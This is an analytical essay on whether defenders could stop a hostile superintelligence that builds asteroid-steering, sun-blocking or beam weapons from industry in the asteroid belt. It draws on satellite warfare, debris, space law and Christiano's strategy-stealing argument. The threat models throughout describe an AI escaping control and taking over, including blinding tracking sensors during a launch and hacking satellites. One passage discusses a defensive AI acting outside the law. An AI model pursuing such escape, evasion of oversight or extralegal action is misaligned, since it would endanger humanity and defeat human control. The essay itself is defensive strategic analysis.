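Deflection was only a proposal in 1994. In September 2022, the American spacecraft DART hit Dimorphos, a moon about 170 metres across that orbits the asteroid Didymos. NASA reports that the impact shortened the moon's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (Makadia, Chesley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 micrometres per second. This was the first measured human effect on a natural body's orbit around the Sun.

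The DART impact changed the speed of Dimorphos, which has a mass of about 2.7 billion kilograms, by about 2.6 millimetres per second. Changing a ten-kilometre asteroid's speed by the required two centimetres per second would take nearly four million such impacts. DART therefore showed that the method works on small bodies, which can destroy a city or a region, but not that anyone can move one large enough to threaten human survival.

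The test also showed that the push from an impact is hard to predict. Debris flying off the asteroid adds to the push, and before the new measurements the total could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9 times what the spacecraft alone supplied. In *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the debris from images and got a factor of 2.13, with an uncertainty of about 9%. In their representative model, the fastest 4% of the debris by mass supplied 71% of the extra push. In *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, Greenwood (2026) describes more surprises that Europe's Hera spacecraft found when it arrived in November 2026: a crater had flattened one whole face of the moon Dimorphos, which was tumbling, and hundreds of boulders were orbiting the asteroid pair.

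Such uncertainty hurts an attacker more than a defender, because a defender can push the asteroid harder than necessary. To hit Earth with an asteroid that would otherwise have passed at the Moon's distance, an attacker must get the total push right to within about 1.7%. A superintelligence could do this with many small corrections, but it would need machines on or near the asteroid for years, where defenders might see them.

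Those machines could also steer the asteroid. Any miss is good enough for the defender, but that advantage disappears if the asteroid can return to its course after every push. The outcome then depends on which side can deliver more momentum. The attacker has millions of tonnes of rock on the asteroid to throw, while the defender must send everything from Earth. The attacker could also defend the asteroid with lasers, as in *Colder Wars*.

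Defenders would do better to destroy the engines than to push against them. Without engines the asteroid could no longer steer, and a single push would make it miss if enough time remained. Sagan and Ostro estimate that a single push of more than about one metre per second would break an asteroid apart. If defenders disabled the engines less than about ten weeks before impact, any single push strong enough to make the asteroid miss would also break it apart. They would then need many gentler pushes, or would have to scatter the pieces widely enough that most missed.

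### Blocking the Sun

A screen in space could harm Earth by blocking sunlight and cooling the planet, whereas a beam would heat it. The natural place for a screen is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where the gravity of the Sun and Earth lets an object keep pace with Earth. A disc there with a radius of about 13,300 kilometres would put the whole planet in full shadow. Its area would be about 550 million square kilometres, slightly more than Earth's surface.

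A screen that blocked only a tenth of Earth's sunlight would still be catastrophic, cooling the surface by about 7°C before climate feedbacks. It would need an area of about 15 million square kilometres, a little less than that of Russia. Unlike a beam, a screen needs no power plant or precise optics.

The screen would be very hard to hide. Anyone with a telescope and a solar filter would see black shapes crossing the Sun long before Earth cooled. Even 150,000 square kilometres, one hundredth of the area needed, would cover 0.1% of the Sun's disc, a change that solar observatories can measure. The screen would also be very exposed to attack. It would be four times as far away as the Moon, and a projectile travelling at 20 kilometres per second could reach it in less than a day.

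An attacker could place the screen much closer to the Sun, where defenders would find it harder to reach. The screen would no longer keep pace with Earth, so it would have to be a band all the way round the Sun. At Mercury's distance, the band would have to be about 850,000 kilometres high, with about 0.7% of the area of a complete swarm. An industry large enough to build it would have had a beam able to burn Earth's surface many years earlier. Blocking the Sun therefore makes more sense as a side effect of building a swarm than as a weapon.

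### Breaking the weapon while it is small

Defenders' best opportunity is that collectors are thin. Heating a black sheet that weighs one kilogram per square metre by 1,000°C takes only about a million joules per square metre, far less energy than it takes to make a solar panel today. A laser on the ground with an aperture of one kilometre and a power of 100 billion watts, about half a percent of what humanity uses, could heat such a sheet in the nearest part of the belt to about 1,000°C within seconds. Nobody has built such a laser, and clouds would often block it, but a superintelligence that could build a hostile swarm could presumably build this too.

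The collectors would need a lot of fuel to keep dodging the defenders' light. The defenders' aiming data would be 30 minutes old by the time the light reached the belt, and the lit spot would be about 330 metres in radius. A small collector could escape it by changing its speed by 0.2 metres per second every half-hour. Over a year, those changes would add up to 3.5 kilometres per second, which a thin sheet with little room for fuel could not sustain for long.

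Projectiles would damage a thin-film collector less than the fragility objection suggests. A satellite is fragile because it packs essential parts into a small space, but a pebble that goes through a thin film leaves a hole not much bigger than itself, and the rest keeps working. If a tonne of gravel in one-gram pieces were spread evenly over a square kilometre of film, and each piece made a hole of about one square centimetre, the film would lose about 0.01% of its collecting area. Defenders would do better to aim at the factories, computers and mirrors, though an attacker could bury these inside an asteroid.

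A few hits would not start a chain reaction in a young swarm either. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how quickly an unguided swarm destroys itself when fragments from each collision cause more collisions. The average time before a collector hits another is roughly its orbital period divided by the fraction of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. A complete, randomly arranged swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun could turn to dust within days of losing its guidance. But a Libya-sized swarm scattered through the belt would intercept less than a trillionth of the Sun's light, and its collectors could go for hundreds of billions of years without colliding. A chain reaction could destroy a nearly finished swarm if defenders could disable its guidance, but its owner would have been able to burn Earth years earlier.

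The attacker can also shoot down projectiles sent against its array. Even the ten-kilometre array in the belt would be a powerful defence, although distant projectiles could dodge its beam. A projectile that accelerates at a tenth of Earth's surface gravity takes 1.4 seconds to move one metre, so it could dodge until it was about 210,000 kilometres away. At 20 kilometres per second, it would cover the remaining distance in three hours. If destroying each projectile took one second, the array could destroy ten thousand in that time. Defenders could still overwhelm it by sending more projectiles, or sending them from several directions at once, but the installation would no longer be easy to destroy.

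A laser on the ground would face the same problem, because it can't dodge. But its power plants and computers could use the deep shelter and ocean cooling that Branwen describes. Defenders could also build many lasers and keep most of them covered until firing. These advantages would keep defensive AI systems working much longer than they would keep people on the surface alive.

### Building further out

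The space post answers the fragility objection by suggesting that an AI could build its weapon further away. Distance protects the attacker, but the drawbacks grow quickly. The table assumes 700 watts of laser power per square metre at Earth's distance from the Sun, projectiles travelling in a straight line at 20 kilometres per second, and panels that would take one month at Earth's distance to generate the energy used to make them.

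| Attacker's distance from the Sun | Collectors needed to scorch all land in ten days | Age of aiming data for either side | Projectile's flight from Earth | Time for a panel to repay its energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit, 0.39 astronomical units | 36,000 km² | 10 minutes | 8 weeks | 5 days |
| Asteroid belt, about 2.7 | 1.7 million km² | 30 minutes | 5 months | 7 months |
| Jupiter's orbit, 5.2 | 6.6 million km² | 70 minutes | 1 year | 27 months |
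| Neptune's orbit, 30 | 220 million km² | 8 hours | 7 years | 75 years |

Delay does not hinder an attacker firing at Earth, because Earth follows a predictable path, and it makes the attacker's own moving parts harder to hit. A beam fired from Neptune's distance through a one-kilometre aperture would be only about five kilometres in radius when it reached Earth. The reply is correct in these respects.

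Weak sunlight limits the power of a solar-powered weapon far from the Sun. In Hibberd's calculations, an array 90 astronomical units from the Sun produces no more power than one a tenth as wide at about ten. Weak sunlight also slows the industry that has to build the weapon. If panels at Neptune's distance take 75 years to generate the energy used to make them, a solar-powered industry there can't double in months or even years, and defenders have generations to notice it.

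An attacker could escape this limit with fusion reactors fuelled by hydrogen from icy bodies. It could also grow near the Sun and move outwards later, but defenders could then see and reach it during its years of fastest growth. Large, light mirrors would help a little by concentrating sunlight on fewer panels, though the mirrors would still need the full area. Without fusion, the reply probably works no further out than the belt or Jupiter's orbit. Fusion makes the reply strong, because a reactor works as well at Neptune's distance as anywhere else and doesn't need vast collectors that telescopes can see.

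### The size at which defenders find it

The outcome depends above all on how large the attacker's industry is when the defenders discover it and start to act. For a solar-powered industry in the belt that began with one square kilometre of collectors, the main thresholds are these:

| Collecting area | What it makes possible | Time to reach it, doubling monthly | Time to reach it, doubling every eight months |
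|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | Nudging a large asteroid that already passes very close to Earth | 3 months | 2 years |
| 100 km² | A laser that can destroy satellites and approaching projectiles | 7 months | 4 years |
| 200,000 km² | As much power as humanity uses now | 18 months | 12 years |
| 1.7 million km² | Scorching all of Earth's land in ten days | 21 months | 14 years |
| 17 million km² | As much power as defenders could use on Earth without warming it by more than about 1°C | 2 years | 16 years |

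Defenders should win if they find the installation before it reaches about 100 square kilometres and have weapons ready. Readiness matters most when the installation grows quickly. If defenders launch projectiles on the day they discover one square kilometre of collectors, the projectiles arrive five months later. If the collector area doubles every month, it would by then be about 35 square kilometres, still below the threshold. If the defenders debated for two months before launching, it would be about 140 square kilometres, and the installation would have a working laser. If the area doubled every eight months, it would be less than two square kilometres when the projectiles arrived, even after the debate.

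While the attacker has between 100 and a few hundred thousand square kilometres of collectors, Earth still has more power, and either side might win. The defenders can burn collectors from the ground if they have already built the lasers and can keep them working. The attacker can destroy satellites and launch pads, making it harder for the defenders to send anything into space. This stage lasts less than a year if the attacker's industry doubles every month, and about seven years if it doubles every eight months.

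Once the swarm exceeds about 1.7 million square kilometres, defenders on Earth have probably lost the surface. They might still damage the swarm, but the attacker needs only ten days of firing and can replace collectors faster than a much weaker opponent can burn them. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to warnings about wars in space, argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage over invaders from another star unless the gap in technology was huge. In this case the attacker is already inside the system, and its industrial lead could be as decisive as a huge gap in technology.

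Asteroids are the main exception to this ordering, because an industry far too small to burn Earth could redirect one. Defenders would probably win if they tracked every large body that came close to Earth, noticed an asteroid's change of course years before impact, and were free to reach it and push it back. They would lose if they first noticed a large, guided and well-defended asteroid a few weeks before impact, even if the industry behind it was tiny.

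## What Earth orbit shows about attack, defence and denial

Nobody has fought over the asteroid belt, so every estimate of who would win there comes from calculation, but Earth orbit offers some evidence. Rival powers keep valuable satellites there, rely on them in the war in Ukraine, and have weapons that can destroy them. Military writers disagree about whether orbit favours attackers, largely because they disagree about what a defender has to protect.

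### Cheap weapons and expensive satellites

In *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), Goodman, a US Space Force major, argues that attack in orbit is getting easier. Goodman points out that disabling a satellite costs far less than building one. Satellites are also becoming easier to launch and move, and mobility usually helps attackers. Launches worldwide rose from 50 in 2000 to 182 in 2022, and with refuelling in orbit, armed satellites would not have to save fuel. Better tracking also makes it harder for defenders to hide. The title slightly overstates the claim, because Goodman uses "offence dominance" to mean only that attack is easier than usual, though it may still be harder than defence.

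Attacking a satellite system appears to cost much less than building one. GPS needs at least 24 satellites, which would cost about $11.9 billion at $497 million each. In one experiment, a $420 radio jammed a drone's GPS reception at close range, and a jammer with a militarily useful range might cost tens of thousands of dollars. In 2008 the United States spent $40–60 million to shoot down one of its own failed spy satellites, which had cost hundreds of millions. Goodman calculates a ratio of 1:4 from this, strongly in favour of attack.

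But these figures compare the price of a weapon with the price of its target, and preventing an attack may cost much less than the target did. A jammer affects only the receivers within its range. A defender can respond by using better aerials or bombing the jammer, without buying more satellites. The satellite shot down in 2008 couldn't dodge, and nobody was trying to protect it.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from military theory. Defenders on land usually have supply bases nearby, places to hide and positions to fortify, while attackers weaken as they advance. In orbit, defenders have few of these advantages and attackers weaken less. Kleitz concludes that defending in space means counterattacking at once. If that is right, defensive AI systems whose owners forbid them to fight in space could defend very little there.

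### A belief that feeds arms races

Armed forces mainly use orbit to gather and send information. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend (2020), then a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, argues that defence should be measured by whether they can still do this after an attack, rather than by whether each satellite survives. Townsend accepts that a single satellite is almost impossible to defend, because its orbit is predictable, its technology is often out of date by launch, and it usually can't do its job from anywhere else.

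Townsend therefore gives three ratings. Attack has a strong advantage against a single satellite. Against a constellation, a group of satellites that work together, the balance is roughly neutral and depends on how many satellites it has and how easily the owner can replace them. Defence has a slight advantage when an attacker wants to stop a whole country from using space, because a signal can move to another satellite in moments and commercial satellites can fill many gaps. Satellites that warn of missile launches are an exception because there are few of them, nothing else can do their job, and an attack on them might look like the start of a nuclear war.

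Townsend thinks the common belief that attackers have the advantage is dangerous because it makes restraint look reckless, so governments arm when they could have reassured each other. Tools are also hard to tell from weapons, which makes this worse. In 2021 a Chinese craft called SJ-21 towed a dead Chinese satellite out of the way, and Goodman notes that American commanders saw it could do the same to one of their satellites.

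Goodman treats the spread of anti-satellite weapons as a sign that governments agree that attack is easier than defence. Townsend's account explains the same trend as a shared mistake, so the trend doesn't settle which is easier. Both writers still recommend spending more on defence.

### Thousands of satellites against one missile

Constellations have grown enormously since Townsend wrote. About 2,200 satellites were active in December 2019, and about 15,800 in May 2026. Van Son, in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, works out what this does to an attacker's costs, using prices from a time when SpaceX's Starlink internet network had 3,271 satellites. A $67 million rocket carried about 50 of them, and each cost up to $500,000 to build, so one satellite in orbit cost about

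$67 million / 50 + $0.5 million = $1.84 million.

The missile that the United States used in 2008 costs about $9.5 million, five times as much as the satellite it would destroy. At these prices, shooting down all 3,271 satellites would have cost $31 billion, and replacing them $6 billion. Losing one satellite would hardly matter to users, because their terminals would connect to another.

The result is different if one weapon can disable many satellites. A $1 billion weapon would pay for itself if it disabled about 540. A nuclear explosion in orbit might disable that many. Goodman mentions the alarm in 2024 over a suspected Russian nuclear weapon for use in space. Van Son also assumes that the owner can keep launching replacements, which requires factories and launch sites that an enemy could bomb.

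### Anti-satellite tests and the war in Ukraine

Anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. The tests confirm that a missile can hit a satellite on a predictable path. They are weak evidence about an attack on an opponent who resists, because each country fired at its own satellites.

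The report covers 13 countries that are developing ways to attack satellites, and finds that only non-destructive methods are in use in active wars. Radio jamming is one of these methods, and Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes its growing use. Countries have reason to avoid destroying satellites because the debris can hit anyone's satellites, including the attacker's, whereas jamming stops when the operator switches it off.

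Starlink in Ukraine is the best test so far of the constellation argument. A Russian cyberattack disrupted Ukrainian communications on the first morning of the 2022 invasion, and Starlink was working there within days. Russia has threatened the network since October 2022. *Leaked Slides Show China, Russia's Plan to Destroy Starlink* (Chiu, 2026) describes a presentation from a November 2023 military forum, with Chinese-Russian proposals ranging from diplomatic pressure to physically disabling the satellites. Ukrainian forces were still relying on the network in October 2026.

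The serious interruption that month came from the network's own side. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones began to lose their connection to Starshield, Starlink's military version, when they flew faster than 160 kilometres per hour. The limit fell to 60–80 kilometres per hour the next day and rose again a day later. The order came from inside the White House, according to two American officials and a Western one cited in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026).

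Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later gave the danger of anti-satellite attack as a main reason why Starlink must stay civilian. In the post, quoted in Meduza's *Elon Musk argues that the threat of Russian anti-satellite attacks* (2026), he warned of a "domino effect of destruction" that would make space unusable. If this was the real reason for the limits, the threat of attack achieved part of what an actual attack on thousands of satellites might have failed to achieve. But the political dispute between Washington and Kyiv at the time may explain the limits better.

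In a second incident that month, on 17 October, a single Russian military satellite, Kosmos 2612, approached ICEYE-X36, an American-registered radar satellite with links to the Ukrainian war effort. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) estimates that it may have come within a few hundred metres, while a tracking service cited in The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) put the distance at 26 metres. *‘The West can’t stop me’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the United States blamed Russia at the United Nations. Russia has not disclosed the satellite's mission, so the Americans could tell from good tracking where it was but not whether they were watching an inspection, a threat or the first step of an attack.

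Governments are preparing for both defence and attack, as the theories would suggest. Japan, France, India and Germany are building or planning "bodyguard" satellites to protect valuable ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*. In November 2026 Ukraine's parliament created a Space Forces branch meant to destroy Russian satellites, according to Mukhina (2026), *Russia is building its own Starlink to guide drones like Shaheds*. Russia had launched 32 satellites that year for a network to guide its drones. A constellation that small is still vulnerable, since 32 missiles at Van Son's price would cost about $300 million. However, Ukraine would first need a missile that could reach the satellites.

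### Satellites that are slow to patch

Hacking could be cheaper than missiles, and satellite owners are slow to respond to it. A satellite's computer is hard to replace in orbit. Townsend says many military satellites take almost a decade to design and stay in orbit for 10 to 15 years, so their equipment can be more than twenty years behind an attacker's. Operators can send new software by radio, but old hardware may not be able to run it. Responsibility for security is also split among many companies and agencies under different national rules. Secure World Foundation reports major breaches of the European Space Agency's computers and says some communications satellites don't encrypt their data.

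An AI system that was superhuman at hacking could probably take over many commercial satellites before their owners fixed the flaws it exploited. This would not give it control of Earth, because most essential services have some backup on the ground and the best-protected military satellites would be much harder to capture. It might gain more by blinding, for a few weeks, the sensors that watch launches and track objects in orbit, while a rocket carrying mining machines left for the asteroid belt.

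### Whether debris could close the way out

Musk's warning raises a larger possibility, that a war in orbit could trap everyone on Earth. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, studied this in December 2025 in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). The basic model gives the number of fatal collisions that a departing rocket should expect:

E = n × σ × v × T,

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the rocket's cross-section, v its speed relative to the debris and T the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E).

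Moorhouse estimates n × v from the rate at which debris destroys satellites, and gets about 10⁻¹¹ fatal hits per square metre per second. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres takes about 500 seconds to cross the crowded region, so

E = 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one loss in two million launches. The figure is tiny because a satellite stays among the debris for years and a departing rocket only for minutes.

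A chain reaction of collisions, known as Kessler syndrome, would raise n. Let N be the number of objects in low orbit, L the number that people launch each year, λ the share that leaves orbit each year, and β a measure of how often objects collide and break up. The yearly change in N is then

L − λN + βN².

Collisions grow with the square of N, so once N exceeds λ/β, debris multiplies even if launches stop. The number of objects can level off only if L is no more than λ²/(4β). If 5% of objects leave orbit each year and β is one in a million, that limit is 625 launched objects a year. The world launched about 3,000 in 2024, and at that rate the number of objects in the model grows from 20,000 to more than 200,000 in 35 years. If clean-up could raise the share leaving to 12% a year, the limit would be 3,600, and the number would settle at about 35,000.

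Moorhouse thinks a runaway more likely than not within about ten years of an explosion in industrial growth, if clean-up stays poor and operators keep breaking disposal rules. The model is crude, and it exaggerates the later stages because small fragments hit each other less often than whole satellites do. But even a severe cascade would leave the way out open:

| Debris in low orbit | Expected fatal collisions per launch | Chance of getting through |
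|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.0000005 | Almost 100% |
| After a severe accidental cascade | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| The same, with 50 times as much material | 0.25 | 78% |
| Deliberate, about 12,000 tonnes, worst case | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Deliberate, about 120,000 tonnes, worst case | 100 | Practically none |

Musk is therefore right about satellites. In the milder of the two cascades, a typical satellite would face fatal collisions at a rate of about two a year, which would make low orbit nearly useless. But he is probably wrong about departures from Earth, because rockets could still pass through low orbit in that cascade with a loss rate of one in 200.

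### Debris that someone releases on purpose

Deliberate debris is more dangerous because whoever releases it can choose its size. The tonnages in the table differ from Moorhouse's because they correct two errors in the study. Moorhouse calculates that 100 expected collisions would take 5.8 × 10⁸ kilograms of debris, which is 580,000 tonnes, but the study gives 58,000. The second error makes the estimate too high, because a rocket moving at ten kilometres per second for 500 seconds travels 5,000 kilometres relative to the debris, but this part of the calculation uses 1,000. Correcting both errors gives about 120,000 tonnes, twice the printed amount. The cost at roughly present launch prices also doubles, from about $60 billion to $120 billion.

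These worst-case figures assume that every fragment is the most damaging size and that every hit destroys the rocket, although satellites today survive or avoid at least 99% of potentially lethal encounters. Moorhouse expects an attacker would need perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as much. Even the smaller of the two amounts for a deliberate attack would then be 120,000 to 12 million tonnes, or 8 to 800 times the mass of everything people now have in orbit.

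Shields would improve the odds further. In a common design, a thin outer sheet shatters an incoming fragment, and the wall behind it only has to stop a spreading cloud of dust. For a fragment one centimetre across, Moorhouse finds that the wall must be about 7 millimetres thick, compared with 46 millimetres for a solid plate. That calculation leaves out the fragment's mass. Including it in the study's formula gives about 8 millimetres, which doesn't change the conclusion. Rocket tanks are already about 5 millimetres thick. If an attacker found debris that the outer sheet couldn't shatter, rockets would need much heavier armour.

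Adding shields also works better than launching more rockets. With ten expected fatal collisions per launch, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance that one got through. With a hundred, it would take more launches than there are grains of sand on Earth. But shields that stopped 99% of the fragments would reduce the hundred expected collisions to one, and 37% of launches would succeed. If the shields stopped 99.9%, about 90% of launches would succeed.

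The record of the International Space Station is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The station has a cross-section of about 2,000 square metres and has been in orbit for more than 24 years. At the rate debris destroys ordinary satellites, it should have suffered 5 to 48 fatal hits, but it has suffered none. Its shields and avoidance manoeuvres explain some of this. But it orbits below the worst of the debris, at an altitude where Moorhouse guesses that exposure is 10 to 100 times lower, and that might explain most of the difference.

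Political opposition would stop many attempts before shields were needed. All the world's rockets carried about 2,000 tonnes of payload in 2024, so nobody could launch tens of thousands of tonnes quickly without others noticing. Rivals could wreck the launch sites, rush their own craft into space before debris blocked the way, or unite against the culprit, whose satellites would be lost along with everyone else's. Fine debris also falls out of low orbit within days to months, so the culprit would have to keep replacing it. Moorhouse concludes that departing rockets probably have the advantage, and worries more that a rogue state might threaten to destroy everyone's satellites. Losing them could remove the means of detecting missile launches and checking arms treaties, and make a nuclear first strike more tempting.

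The study leaves out other ways of stopping a launch, such as sabotage on the ground or weapons that hit rockets as they climb, and accepts that these might work far better than debris. Weapons in orbit would have easy targets, because a climbing rocket is fragile and can't hide, but most of the weapons would always be over some other part of the world. A weapon 500 kilometres up that could reach 1,000 kilometres in any direction would cover about 0.5% of the globe, so the owner would need around 190 in orbit for each one within range of a given launch site. Defenders could launch many rockets at once from one place to overwhelm the few weapons nearby. That might succeed against an owner with a few hundred weapons, but it would probably fail against a hostile AI that could send hundreds of thousands from its factories in the asteroid belt.

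### What carries over to deep space

In deep space, the constellation argument favours the attacker. A hostile AI's swarm of collectors would be a constellation of thousands or millions of cheap, similar parts that its factories could replace. Van Son's arithmetic would work against defenders who shot at them one by one, and each projectile would take months to arrive. Townsend's ratings are another reason to strike while the swarm is small, or to aim at its factories and computers.

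The slight advantage Townsend gives the defence is less reassuring when human survival is at stake. A country can still use space after losing a tenth of its satellites, but a defence against guided asteroids has failed if it lets a tenth of them through. Townsend also excludes weapons that fire from space at the ground, and expects them to create a very unstable situation in which each side feels pressure to shoot first. A beam or an asteroid aimed at Earth would be such a weapon.

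Rival AI systems may show none of the restraint that governments have shown in orbit. Governments depend on satellites, face the same risk from debris, and have cities and launch sites that others can bomb. An AI with all its industry in the asteroid belt would lose little if low orbit became unusable, and nobody could punish it by attacking a launch site on Earth. It might also care less than a human attacker about whether low orbit stayed unusable, because a fast-growing industry could gain a decisive lead in a few months.

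Watching the asteroid belt is much harder than watching Earth orbit. Ground-based radar can track objects in low orbit as small as about five or ten centimetres, but a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. An echo from the middle of the belt at its closest to Earth would be about 6 × 10²² times weaker than one from the same object 550 kilometres up, so defenders would have to rely on telescopes. Even precise tracking does not reveal a machine's purpose, as the approach to ICEYE-X36 showed.

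Debris could not close deep space to anyone. The asteroid belt has roughly a hundred trillion times the volume of the crowded shell around Earth, so the same amount of debris would be spread that much more thinly. Access to space can be blocked, if at all, only close to Earth, where every rocket must pass. At first that helps the defenders, who can inspect payloads and guard launch sites while the hostile AI's machines are still on the ground. That advantage ends once the machines have left, because then only the defenders still have to pass through low orbit.

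## Whether human institutions would let their AI hold space

Defenders need permission to follow a hostile AI into deep space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that they might not get it, because the owners of a defensive AI may oppose colonising space, lack a mandate for it or face other constraints, possibly legal ones.

Some of these obstacles would be easier to remove than others. A minister who opposes expansion can change their mind in a day, but a new mandate may need legislation, and a treaty binds a government until it withdraws. However, the law forbids less than one might expect, and the lack of a mandate is the more serious problem.

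### What space law forbids

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Under Article IV, countries may not station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. They must use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, which rules out military bases, fortifications and weapons tests there.

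Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in open space, so an army could keep interceptors or modest lasers in orbit around the Sun, though it could not build a fort on an asteroid. A laser able to burn a continent might be banned as a weapon of mass destruction, but the treaty does not define that term. The treaty also bars defenders from keeping nuclear charges in space to deflect an asteroid.

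Mining has a firmer legal basis. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from owning an asteroid, but it does not settle who owns the metal a miner extracts from one. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own, use and sell what they extract, but disclaims American sovereignty over the place it came from. More than fifty countries, not including China and Russia, have signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020. Under the Accords, extracting resources is not in itself appropriation, and operators may announce temporary safety zones in which others should avoid interfering with their work.

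Space law distinguishes between using resources and keeping others away from them. A company can lawfully fill part of the asteroid belt with mines and solar collectors if its government authorises and supervises the work. Keeping everyone else out would be unlawful, because the Outer Space Treaty guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. The lawful method therefore takes more resources than the unlawful one. An owner that used nearly the whole belt would arguably have appropriated it, but the treaty set up no court to decide this.

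A government must give a year's notice to withdraw from the treaty. If it waited for a threat before deciding to fortify an asteroid, it would have to break the treaty or lose a year to a growing rival. The treaty relies on governments to supervise their own citizens and companies, so it would not slow an escaped AI.

### Five legal forms for a defensive AI

Mandates are harder to get around. Otto and SammyDMartin identify five kinds of organisation that lawfully fight dangerous people, and suggest a defensive AI could take any of these forms. The last column of this table applies space law and the general law on the use of force to their definitions.

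| Legal form | What it may do on Earth | What it could lawfully do in deep space |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' own systems from clear attackers | Guard clients' spacecraft and, with a licence, mine and build |
| Police | Act on its own state's territory once somebody breaks the law | Enforce the law on craft registered in its own country |
| Army | Fight foreign enemies under the law of war, but not usually its own citizens | Station conventional weapons in open space and use them in self-defence |
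| Secret service | Operate covertly at home or abroad, sometimes outside local law | Watch the belt; sabotage might be legal at home but would usually break international law |
| Sovereign, an AI that has taken over the functions of a state | Anything the constitution allows | License industry, direct the other four and give notice of withdrawal from the treaty |

An AI police force would have particular difficulty with a build-up in the asteroid belt. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that such a force could not prevent a takeover that broke no law or happened outside its territory. Stealing a rocket is a crime, but mining an asteroid and building solar collectors generally aren't, and the belt is outside every state's territory. States keep jurisdiction over the spacecraft they register, but the registration rules deal with objects launched from Earth. Nobody has settled who has jurisdiction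 over a machine built in the belt from local metal.

Whether others can step in to stop an offensive AI also depends on its owner. An owner who has lost control of it can give them permission, but one who wants it to take over, or sincerely believes it is harmless, will refuse. In that case, Otto and SammyDMartin think that perhaps only an official police AI could step in, and only after the offensive AI had broken the law. If the offensive AI behaved like an ordinary mining company until its weapon was ready, its first clear offence might be firing it.

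An army has the opposite limitation. It could attack a foreign installation, but it would struggle to call this self-defence unless the target had already attacked or was about to, and the other country might treat the strike as an act of war. The army would normally have no authority over an installation that belonged to a company in its own country. A secret service could act earlier, but discovery could also lead to war, and a launch into deep space is hard to conceal.

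A defensive AI could ignore the law, but Otto and SammyDMartin expect this to cause a public backlash that would grow with the system's power. In an extreme case, the AI would have to take over the world itself to act even slightly outside the law. Governments could loosen the rules for defensive AI, but this might endanger their own citizens and would be hard to do while the public knew little about the danger.

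Handing the AI to a government would give the AI more legal freedom to act. A government could license a company to build in the belt and send an army to protect the company's machines. The sovereign could also do both on its own authority, unlike the first four forms. But Otto and SammyDMartin doubt that people would necessarily accept a sovereign. If it did not answer to political leaders, it might have to seek its own democratic mandate.

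### Copying an attacker's strategy

Paul Christiano has given a reason to think people would keep their influence even in competition with hostile AI. Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one that does not share their aims, controls 1%. If people also have equally capable aligned AI, it can copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence. For example, if the unaligned AI finds a clever way to make money, the aligned AI can use the same method and pay the profits to its owners.

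Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

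The rest of the argument relies on symmetry. People's resources can be divided into 99 parts, each as large as the AI's. If the group controlling each part does as well as the AI, people can expect to keep 99% of the influence. They might do even better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

A ban on expansion that binds only the defenders breaks this symmetry. Suppose the AI moves its 1% of industry to the asteroid belt and keeps doubling it, while people's industry stays the same size. The AI catches up after about seven doublings, and after twenty it has more than 10,000 times as much as people do. Even if people's industry grew to the heat limit on Earth, about 85 times present power use, the AI would catch up after about 13 doublings. A ban would preserve the symmetry if it bound everyone and somebody enforced it.

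Christiano considers the speed of colonisation but does not think it matters much, because decisions made today can change its date by only a few decades, while stars last for billions of years. That is a good reason to think humanity as a whole would lose very little from a delay. The argument does not apply to defenders who have a rival, since a delay of a few years might decide which of them controls the Solar System.

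Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail:

1. People may be unable to align capable AI systems, and so unable to use them to compete.
2. Values may change from one generation to the next.
3. Institutions may pursue aims of their own, and some aims may make an institution more competitive than others.
4. People are fragile, so an AI can threaten them with a plague or the loss of the ecosystems they need.
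5. Anyone who manipulates an owner also changes what the owner's AI does.
6. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
7. A minority may threaten to destroy the world unless it gets a bigger share.
8. Reckless actors can take risks that careful ones won't.
9. AI systems with simple, explicit goals may cooperate more easily than people do.
10. Civilisations like ours may also exist in simulations, where different strategies might work.
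11. People want things other than long-term influence, so they may invest less in gaining it.

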